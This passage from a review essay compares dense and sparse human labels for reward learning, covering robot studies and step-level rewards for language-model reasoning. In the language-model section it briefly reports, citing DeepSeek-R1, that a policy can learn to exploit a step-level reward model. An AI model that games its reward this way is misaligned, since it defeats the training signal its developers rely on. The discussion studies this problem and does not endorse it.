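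For the step labels, a network trained only on the labelled episodes gave mixed results, and on some tasks its policies did no better than direct imitation of the demonstrations. Adding the unlabelled episodes, again with every step marked as a failure, brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward, even though some of the added episodes were successes. Having up to eight times as many step labels substantially improved the results without unlabelled episodes, but they seldom matched the results with them, which hardly changed. How the researchers used the unlabelled episodes therefore mattered more than how many step labels they had.

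The best sparse-label method also came close to the true reward on several tasks, whereas imitation reached only one-third to two-thirds of that level. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary when 200 to 300 demonstrations are available, but could help match this performance when only 20 to 50 are.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, but it relied on extra annotation. The researchers chose each reward model's settings by measuring how well it distinguished successful steps from unsuccessful ones in a separate set of 59 to 101 annotated episodes per task, which is more episodes than the step-label method trained on. A project that had only success marks could not have tuned its model this way.

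The researchers never ran the sparse-label method on only 16 to 47 episodes, so the experiment shows that step labels were enough with few demonstrations, but not that success marks would have failed.

Success labels covered 6 to 12 times as many episodes as step labels. If both methods needed that many episodes to reach their equal performance, step labels would save human time whenever labelling an episode's steps takes less than 6 times as long as marking its success. That seems easy when each step is labelled "done" or "not done", because an annotator only has to find when the task is finished. But the researchers fixed the number of episodes in advance, and either method might have needed fewer. Counting the time needed to record the demonstrations, which this calculation omits, would favour step labels further.

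The simulator produced all the labels, so they had none of the lag, drift or personal scales of human labels. They were also binary, so they left out judgements of partial progress, which are the main thing a sketch adds to a success mark. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of knowing when a robot succeeded than about reward sketching.

The results also depended a lot on the learning algorithm. With one of the learned reward models, the algorithm used in the main experiments did reasonably well on all four tasks. A second algorithm struggled to learn anything useful with the same model, though it had reached reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suspect that the first algorithm tolerates errors in the reward because it stays closer to imitation. If they had used the second algorithm throughout, they might have concluded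 that neither type of label works.

Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* that success labels are unsuitable for tasks where the reward can take any value. Walking speed is an example, since no single moment marks success. Konyushkova and colleagues say their methods can be adapted to numerical rewards, but tested only binary ones.

### Comparisons against scores

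In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns less from comparisons than from numerical scores. A program with access to the true reward labelled short segments, either by picking which of two had the higher total reward or by giving each segment's total. When given totals, the reward model learned to predict them by minimising squared error.

On simulated robot tasks, the comparisons worked much better than the totals, even though the totals contain strictly more information, because two totals are enough to work out which is higher. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

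The comparisons did better because of the loss, since they held less information than the totals. If the researchers had turned the totals into rankings, the reward model could have learned from the same comparisons and many more. Likewise, a study that fits the heights of curves by regression and finds that comparisons work better has not shown that the curves contain less information. Ji and Chen avoided this problem by testing regression and local comparisons on the same live feedback, but their experiment therefore compares two uses of dense labels and includes no sparse ones.

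Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, but they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Labeling one exact moment therefore isn't necessarily an advantage. A one-second clip gives the reward model many states to learn from with each answer.

The timing of the labels also mattered. If all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going endlessly. A fair test of sketches against comparisons would therefore have to collect both on the same schedule, or an effect of timing could be mistaken for an effect of label type.

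These scores came from a program and had no human inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons largely because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Better interfaces may reduce that difference. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a few people scored whole trajectories of a simulated arm pressing a button. Alongside each new trajectory, the screen showed four that the person had already scored, chosen because they resembled the new one or had similar predicted returns, and the person could revise the old scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. The experiment with people covered only one task and had no dense labels for comparison, but it shows that sparse scores from people can work when the interface helps them score consistently.

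### Human comparisons and hand-written rewards

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. They trained reward models on these comparisons and on simulated ones, then used the predicted rewards to train policies from recorded behaviour. For reference, they also trained policies on the reward programmers had written for each task.

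The table gives average scores for one learning algorithm and the simplest reward model. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Steering a four-legged robot through mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

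In the mazes, the hand-written reward is sparse, giving 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Human comparisons came within about a point of it. In walking, hopping and running, the hand-written reward scores every step, and comparisons were about eight points behind. Perhaps comparisons lose some of the detail in a dense reward. However, the hand-written reward has an advantage here because it also defines the score. It is also a poor stand-in for a human's reward sketch, because it never lags or drifts.

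The size of the gap also depended on the learning algorithm. With the two other algorithms that Yuan and colleagues tried, agents trained on human comparisons scored 28 and 25 points lower than agents trained on the hand-written reward on the walking, hopping and running tasks. A researcher who used only one of the three algorithms could have concluded that comparisons were nearly as good as a dense reward or much worse, depending on which one they used.

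Policies trained on human comparisons sometimes performed very differently from those trained on simulated comparisons. In Breakout, policies scored 33.5 on average with human comparisons and 3.0 with simulated ones. In a driving simulator, 70% of left turns succeeded with human comparisons and 52% with simulated ones. Yuan and colleagues think people take a broader view of a clip than a program that adds up rewards does. A ranking of label types based on simulated annotators may not hold for people.

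Yuan and colleagues also collected labels that are denser than a success mark but sparser than a curve. Annotators marked the key moments in a recording, such as picking up a key or opening a door. A network then learned to predict the nearest key moment from the current state, and the policy used the prediction as an intermediate goal. In two simulated mazes, this raised the average score from 59.5 to 131.7 in one and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the other. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the results varied widely. The gain shows that marking key moments can help. Because the policies without key moments received no other human labels in their place, the experiment doesn't show whether marking helps more than spending the same time on comparisons. Yuan and colleagues leave the comparison of feedback types to future work.

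### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made the broadest comparison of label types, although with simulated annotators only. They tested six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, mostly simulated walking robots and driving:

- ratings of a segment from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations by an expert policy
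- corrections, in which the expert policy improves on a segment
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The last two kinds generally produced the best policies. They resemble dense labels in that each applies to a single typical moment. With a rating of 7 for a 50-step segment, the reward model has to infer which steps deserved it, whereas a description gives the reward for one kind of step directly. Descriptions were also more robust to added noise than ratings and comparisons.

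This supports labelling at the level of moments, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such labels from people would be difficult. The program calculated each description by averaging the true rewards over a group of states found by a clustering algorithm. The descriptions were also more precise than the ratings, because they could take any value while ratings had only ten levels. Each group summarised many similar moments, which may explain why these labels did so well when single frames had done badly in the 2017 experiments.

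Each reward model in the test learned from 10,000 labels, regardless of how long those labels would take a person to produce. At four seconds each, 10,000 short comparisons would take about 11 hours, while 10,000 expert demonstrations would take far longer. The noise was also similar in size for every kind of feedback, but people probably make larger errors with some kinds than with others.

Reward models that predicted the true reward accurately did not reliably produce good policies. Agents controlling a simulated humanoid did almost as well as the expert even though the predicted rewards correlated weakly with the true ones, while agents controlling a four-legged robot fell short despite a high correlation. Konyushkova and colleagues found a closer link between accuracy and policy performance in their tasks, but still couldn't use accuracy to predict which reward model would train the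 best policy. A comparison of labels that measures only the reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't show which labels lead to better policies.

### Fine or coarse feedback from people

Researchers also disagree about how finely people should grade behaviour as they watch it. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses only "good" and "bad", arguing that grading requires people to understand the task well and rate it objectively. GUIDE's hovering interface relies on the view that people can express useful intermediate judgements. Neither study tested both formats with the same people and learning method.

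Coarse feedback doesn't remove the timing problem. *DQN-TAMER* reports that even feedback limited to "good" or "bad" could make an agent worse if the learning algorithm ignored the delay. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), binary feedback is more efficient when the algorithm treats it as direct information about which action to choose than when it treats it as a reward. An experiment that changes both the feedback format and how the algorithm interprets it therefore can't show which one made the difference.

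*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compares estimates of how much of the task the robot has completed with scores from 0 to 100 for its performance. The two formats look alike on the screen. In one online study, two groups of 20 people watched the same demonstrations of reaching, pouring and spinning in the same order. One group reported progress, the other gave scores, and both then filled in a workload questionnaire. A second study used two groups of 18 people and a longer task with five variations in how well the robot performed, including one in which it corrected itself.

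The paper concludes that progress contains information that scores do not. This fits the earlier point that an annotator's number can mean several things. For example, a robot halfway through a clumsy attempt may deserve 50 for progress and 20 for performance. But the two online studies compared only the annotations, not policies trained on them, and different people gave the two kinds of label.

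In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, graded answers kept their advantage over coarser choices whether the computer picked pairs at random or chose the most informative ones. But this was again an indirect test, because it measured how well the learned reward predicted further answers.

### Recent robot models: progress, comparisons or both

Researchers now train large robot reward models on far more video than people could label by sketching reward curves. The progress labels for these models mostly come from elapsed time, so the experiments show what dense and sparse labels add to each other but reveal little about curves drawn by people.

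*Robometer* started with a model trained only on this kind of progress. The researchers then added automatically generated comparisons of trajectories. Some paired a normal video with a partly reversed one, and others paired videos of different tasks. In a third version, they added failed attempts and trained the model to prefer a success to a failure.

Kendall's tau measured how closely ranking trajectories by their final reward matched the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The simulated tests used tasks that weren't in the training data, and the real-world tests used new scenes filmed at three institutions.

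| Training labels | Kendall's tau, simulated tasks | Kendall's tau, real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.31 would mean that the model ordered about 66% of the pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82%. The second row is the cleaner evidence for comparisons because the researchers added no failed attempts there. The further gain in the third row comes from new episodes as well as new labels.

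Comparisons helped much less with the order of frames within a successful episode. The correlation between predicted progress and time fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in the simulated tests and rose from 0.93 to 0.95 in the real scenes. When policies were trained on two simulated tasks, they learned fastest with the third version. The researchers chose tasks that a robot can eventually learn from success alone, so this check measured learning speed and not whether the labels made a harder task possible.

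Comparisons should help to rank whole attempts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more candidate reward functions than demonstrations or corrections. A comparison can link any two trajectories, while a demonstration or a correction only shows that one trajectory is better than others from the same starting state. A curve is similarly limited, because it reliably orders only moments from a single episode. But the proof allows comparisons between all possible trajectories, so it doesn't show which label is best when an annotator has one hour.

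*Event2Reward* tests dense labels against sparse ones more directly. Adding the order of moments around marked events to elapsed-time labels raised the robots' average success over training from 19.6% to 36.7%. Adding comparisons of whole trajectories instead, with the same additional episodes, left it at 19.4%. Adding the order of moments worked best on all four simulated tasks.

The tests in *Robometer* and *Event2Reward* measure different things, which would explain why their results seem to contradict each other. A comparison shows that one attempt was better overall, which is what a model needs to rank attempts. The robots in *Event2Reward* were rewarded for changes in progress from one moment to the next, so they benefited from labels that showed when a setback happened. The team that proposed the event labels also ran the *Event2Reward* test, and another team might have found a better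 way to use the comparisons.

A larger experiment covered 40 simulated robot tasks from the LIBERO collection. The robots learned from success alone or from success plus one of three progress models. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training in each of LIBERO's four task groups.

| Reward | Where the progress values come from | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
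|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | None | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | Subtask boundaries that people marked | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| *Robometer* | Elapsed time, with automatic comparisons | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| *Event2Reward* | Elapsed time, with the order around events | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

A dense reward was not always better than a sparse one. On the Goal tasks, robots trained with *Robometer*'s reward did ten points worse than robots rewarded only for success. Misleading shaping rewards can slow learning, and each robot had a limited number of steps to learn. *Event2Reward* and *Robometer* used the same 200 trajectories to adapt to each group of tasks, while Robo-Dopamine used one demonstration per task, so its results are not a fair test of human-marked subtasks.

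In the same paper's real-robot experiments, the researchers adapted the reward models to each of six tasks using five successful and five poor attempts. Marking the events in the poor attempts took about one minute per task. After 30 minutes of training, robots using the reward learned from event labels succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 37.8% using *Robometer*'s reward and 23.3% using a reward for success alone. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, in the same order.

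One minute is short compared with half an hour of robot time, so unequal labelling effort for these ten attempts can't explain much of the difference. Earlier training could explain more of it, because *Event2Reward* had already learned from about 20,000 hours of video and a large collection of annotated attempts. It also used a different underlying model from *Robometer*. The result shows that adding a few well-placed dense labels can take little time, but it doesn't isolate the labels' effect.

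### Step-by-step labels for language models

Work on mathematical reasoning has compared dense and sparse labels more often, because a written solution divides naturally into steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that labels for the final answer alone gave similar rates of correct answers with less labelling, but that getting correct reasoning as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 human labels for individual steps to train a model that picked the best of many solutions to harder problems. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on whether final answers were right. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better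 results in a smaller test where a large reward model labelled the same solutions in both ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a strong reasoning model trained mainly with automatic checks of the final answer. The paper lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because it is hard to define a step and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model. Across these studies, step labels helped most in choosing between finished solutions and in keeping the reasoning sound, while answer checks are hard to improve on when they need no human labelling and the model can make millions of attempts.

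### How close the studies come to a fair test

None of the robot studies had the same people spend equal time on both kinds of label and then compared the resulting policies.

| Study | Labels compared | Main departure from a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Konyushkova and colleagues | Steps and success marks | Simulated labels, on different numbers of episodes |
| Christiano and colleagues | Segment scores and comparisons | Simulated labels, and a loss that suited the scores badly |
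| Metz and colleagues | Six kinds of feedback | Simulated labels, matched by number instead of time |
| *How Much Progress Did I Make?* | Progress and performance scores | Different annotators, and no policies in the online studies |
| *Robometer* | Progress with and without comparisons | Automatic labels, and policies for only two tasks |
| *Event2Reward* | Order around events and whole-trajectory comparisons | Human time not matched |

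A fair test could be done with only 40 hours of labelling. Ten people could each spend two hours sketching episodes and two hours comparing them, using episodes a laboratory already had. This would produce about 1,200 sketches and 6,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained robots on 700 comparisons, and Cabi and colleagues used 1,201 sketches for stacking, so both sets should be large enough to train a policy.

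### Where each kind of label has won

Success marks have been enough where there were hundreds of successful recordings and success was visually unmistakable. A reward model can then learn which frames the successes have in common. For a task such as stacking, a project with plenty of demonstrations should probably start with success marks and add dense labels only if the policy gets stuck.

Step labels have worked best when successes were scarce or when failed attempts made partial progress before a setback. If attempts are labeled only as successes or failures, an arm that drops the object just before the goal gets the same label as an arm that never moves. In *Event2Reward*, labels showing where an attempt went wrong helped the robots far more than labels showing that another attempt was better.

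Comparisons have done better where people lack a common scale or where "half done" has no clear meaning. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and Yuan and colleagues taught a two-legged one repeated front flips with 200. Cabi and colleagues consider cyclic movements like these hard to sketch. Comparisons can also reward partial progress that a sparse reward misses. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to prefer clips in which the agent got closer to passing another car, and agents trained on those choices beat agents trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.
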